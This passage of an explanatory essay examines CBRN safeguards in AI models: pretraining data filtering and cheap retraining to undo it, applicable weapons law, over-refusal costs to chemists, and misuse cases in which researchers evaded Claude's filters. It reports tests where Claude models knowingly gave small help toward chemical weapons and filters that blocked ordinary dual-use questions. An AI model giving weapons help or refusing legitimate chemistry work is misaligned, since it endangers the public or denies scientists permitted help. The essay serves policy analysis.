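Chen and colleagues' study is the most relevant, because their filter covered chemical weapons as well as biological, radiological and nuclear ones. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full text and one on text without the documents that the filter had flagged, and gave both a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7 per cent to 30.8 per cent, on a test where guessing would score 25 per cent. It therefore removed a third of the margin above guessing, with no significant loss on general knowledge, prose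 or code. The result is modest, since two-thirds of that margin remained and the unfiltered model hadn't scored far above guessing to begin with. The researchers also tried adding a second check by the classifier that had done best in preliminary tests, but the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one with no filtering. They suspected that the artificial documents in the preliminary tests were too unlike real ones.

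O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had more success with biology. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, after removing documents that contained suspicious keywords. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects and much worse on questions related to biological threats. They remained much worse on those questions through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing kind of text. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

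The filtered models still did well on questions about hazardous subjects when given a passage containing the answer. This matters because many chatbots can now search the web for such passages. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right passage has less need of a chatbot. That is true, but the person may not understand the passage without help.

Larger models may be easier to filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, in medicine using less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was only about one-thirtieth. They also found that the filtered models were easier to train to refuse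 medical questions, which is evidence against the idea that a model has to know about a weapon in order to refuse to discuss it.

Filtering can be cheap to undo if anyone can download the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 in computing, and they estimated that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made relearning more than 20 times as expensive by suppressing medical knowledge during training. If the same factor applied to O'Brien and colleagues' model, which nobody has shown, an attacker would still need less than $2,000. This weakness matters less for Claude and ChatGPT, because the companies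 run them on their own computers and an attacker would have to steal a model before retraining it.

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people talk to, and only Chen and colleagues dealt with chemical weapons. Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument", because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The company has also explored confining dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the model, so that a trusted laboratory could have the complete version while everyone else has the reduced one.

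Hare's objection is strongest when applied to the specialist's files. Test questions, model answers and threat models gather scattered material in one place, checked by an expert. Such a collection would be more useful to a thief than most of what is on the web, and an engineer could add it to the training data by mistake. In their replies to reporters, neither company said how it protects this material.

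### Is there really no law?

Hare also told the BBC that there is "no international treaty or other regulation for this type of work". Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, gave the fullest version of this argument in April, in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026). Sofi compares the specialists to the inspectors who verify arms treaties. Inspectors answer to governments and international bodies, whereas the specialists answer to a chief executive and a board, who can overrule or dismiss them. A company's own rules are also a weak substitute for law if it can drop them when its rivals speed up. Sofi points out that in February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it couldn't show that its safety measures were adequate. The company explained that such promises don't work unless competitors make them too.

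Taken literally, though, Hare's statement was wrong. At least three sets of rules already applied when the BBC published it.

| Rules | Since | Who must follow them | What they require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1997 | 193 states, which must pass criminal laws for people and companies | Never make chemical weapons or help anyone else to |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; the legal duties behind it began in August 2025 | Companies that sign it; the weapons rules cover their most advanced models | Assess and limit CBRN risks, and report to the EU's AI Office |
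| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, summarise the results, and report serious incidents |

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" anyone to do what it bans. A 1998 US law made it a crime to knowingly give such help. If a chatbot helps a poisoner and nobody at the company realises, the company has probably not broken that law, because it did not help knowingly. The Convention also allows work on protection against chemical weapons, so testing a chatbot for this purpose is legal.

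The Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but Sofi notes that it can't make an AI company hand over test results. In March 2026 the organisation published a report on how AI tools might make harmful chemicals easier to design, and it wants AI companies to cooperate.

The European code comes closer to what Hare found missing. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed. Signatories must always assess their most advanced models for four kinds of risk, including CBRN, and must normally bring in independent evaluators as well.

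SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its list of causes includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. Sofi discusses the European and Californian rules, along with a similar New York law due to take effect in 2027, and concludes that none of them specifically addresses tests for weapons knowledge. This conclusion is too strong, because the first two both name chemical weapons. But California lets each company write its own plan, so a company can comply by following an undemanding one.

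The European code's list of risks and California's also omit conventional explosives, one of the two subjects in Anthropic's job title, so a truck bomb isn't covered, though a dirty bomb counts as radiological. Older American law makes it a crime to teach bomb-making, but again only if the teacher knows the student will use it for violence. A poisoning that killed ten people would fall below California's threshold. None of these rules sets standards for the specialists' work, such as who may write the test questions or how a company must store them.

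Hare's other complaint, that the work is "happening out of sight", holds up better. The European reports go to officials, not the public, and California lets companies black out passages for security reasons. Sofi observes that AI companies publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic, but don't usually give details of any such tests for chemical attacks.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a published list of test questions would show an attacker what an expert thinks is worth asking. Sofi proposes that companies submit the results privately to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. In June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments for a fairly similar system of compulsory testing, external evaluators and continuing disclosure. Sofi and Anthropic therefore agree that the present rules are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, shares that view.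 He complained in September that the country relies on AI companies to block such weapons "voluntarily", as Common Dreams reported.

### Do the filters get in chemists' way?

Very few people who ask chemistry questions are attackers, as in the earlier example of a million questions, so a stricter filter mostly blocks people with a good reason to ask, such as someone developing an antidote or inspecting a factory.

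Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a filter built mainly to stop questions about weapons had increased refusals in ordinary conversations with Claude by 0.38 percentage points. That figure is an average over all topics, including recipes and help with essays, so the rate for chemistry questions could be much higher. If one conversation in a hundred were about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on those, the filter would have blocked 38 per cent of them. This is the extreme case, and the true figure may be close to zero. Neither company is known to have published the rate for chemistry questions alone.

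Removing material from the training data has a similar drawback. When Chen and colleagues made their filter too aggressive, it mainly damaged the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology. The restrictions in biology have also become tighter. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report, says that recent models such as Claude Fable 5 restrict a wide range of dual-use questions that earlier models would have answered.

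The usual proposal is to give verified scientists more access than the public. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a version from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, in which only legitimate scientists could use the biological datasets that are easiest to misuse. Anthropic has similarly concluded that its own models' most advanced biological abilities are safe to offer only to trusted users.

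This would help a chemist at a well-known university more than a student, an amateur or someone at a small firm. It also depends on the company knowing whom to trust. The users who worried Anthropic most in September were working scientists, some of them at credible institutions, and they might well have passed a simple check of qualifications. So the third objection is sound, and better verification would only partly answer it. Because the refusal rate is missing, it is hard to tell how much the objection should count against the hiring. Hiring a specialist might even reduce the problem, because a chemist can tell an antidote from a poison better than a keyword list can.

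### Was the danger real enough?

The evidence is strongest for biological weapons, which were not the subject of Anthropic's March advert. Anthropic's September report describes five cases from 2026 in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported such weapons. The company's filters blocked these efforts in only one case, and only at first, although many headlines said the company had blocked them.

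In that case, the filter blocked requests for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic closed the accounts in May, but the people who ran the service behind them were back within days. They began sending other companies' models the questions that Claude would refuse, and Claude later helped edit the project's research papers.

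In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu. Because of filters on the stronger models, the researcher could use only two of Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help.

The filters did not block the other three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, for a customer of an unauthorised reseller. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In the other two, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, which are a borderline subject because both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties cover them. Anthropic says its filter mostly let this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic closed accounts in these cases too, but only after the work was under way.

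Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of which it considered ordinary civilian science. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all of these projects as potentially concerning, which overstates the finding.

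The New York Times reported the reactions of two outside experts who read the report before publication. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. That is a stronger claim than Anthropic made, because the company couldn't tell whether the research was for weapons. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported the fear that bad actors were secretly trying to use advanced AI to make dangerous pathogens. She too was assuming that the scientists had bad intentions.

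The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking questions. The complaint is partly fair. Anthropic withheld the names, countries and biological agents, so outsiders can't check the cases, and the company benefits from looking both powerful and careful. But it also described three cases that got past its guardrails and a fourth in which the users came back within days. These admissions make the account more believable, because a company that wanted only to advertise its guardrails would be unlikely to include them.

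The cases also don't match the usual argument for the hiring, which is about untrained people. The people involved were scientists, some of whom seem to have had laboratories and state funding, and Claude mainly helped them work faster.

The best evidence on untrained people comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Novices attempted biological tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models and some without. Those with AI were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group completed it that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group tended to start tasks more readily and get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching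 someone do it.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models.

A novice could do very well on a computer-based test with a chatbot's help and still ruin the first experiment in a lab. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used computer-based tests, giving written and multiple-choice questions to 10 novices without a scientific background and longer coding tasks to 47 with some scientific training. Scientists also gave reporters more than a dozen alarming conversations with chatbots, which call for the same caution because an expert can notice and correct an error that a novice may miss. According to Ynet News' *AI chatbots showed scientists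 how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, one of these scientists said that an answer was not fully accurate. Experts also told the reporters that a major biological attack remained unlikely.

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that, in new tests where Claude operated a computer, two Claude models had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". That the models sometimes helped is a good reason to employ someone to find and fix such failures, but the tests don't show that the help would have been useful to an attacker. No trial like the biological one is known for chemistry, and the biological result can't be assumed to apply, because the practical skills are different. The possible harm also differs, since a chemical can't spread from person to person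 as a virus can. But Sofi argues that chemical, explosive and radiological attacks are considerably easier for a motivated attacker to attempt, and that AI companies have studied them less.

There is even less evidence about explosives. Anthropic's September report includes six cases involving conventional weapons. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The filters blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and it test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. In the other cases, Claude wrote targeting software, drafted proposals or helped with purchasing and research. Anthropic does not describe Claude helping anyone make an explosive in any of the six cases. It says it recently added filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development, so it evidently thought its earlier protection was inadequate.

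The hiring can be worthwhile without strong evidence of danger, because the salaries are small compared with the harm it might prevent. American regulators generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, the top salary of $285,000 for Anthropic's policy manager would be justified if the manager prevented one death every 35 years, or lowered the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people by about 1 in 3,500. The evidence on biology probably meets this low standard, and the much weaker evidence on chemicals and explosives may too.

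This calculation leaves out the honest users a stricter filter would refuse. Claude has millions of users, so those refusals could easily cost more than the salary.
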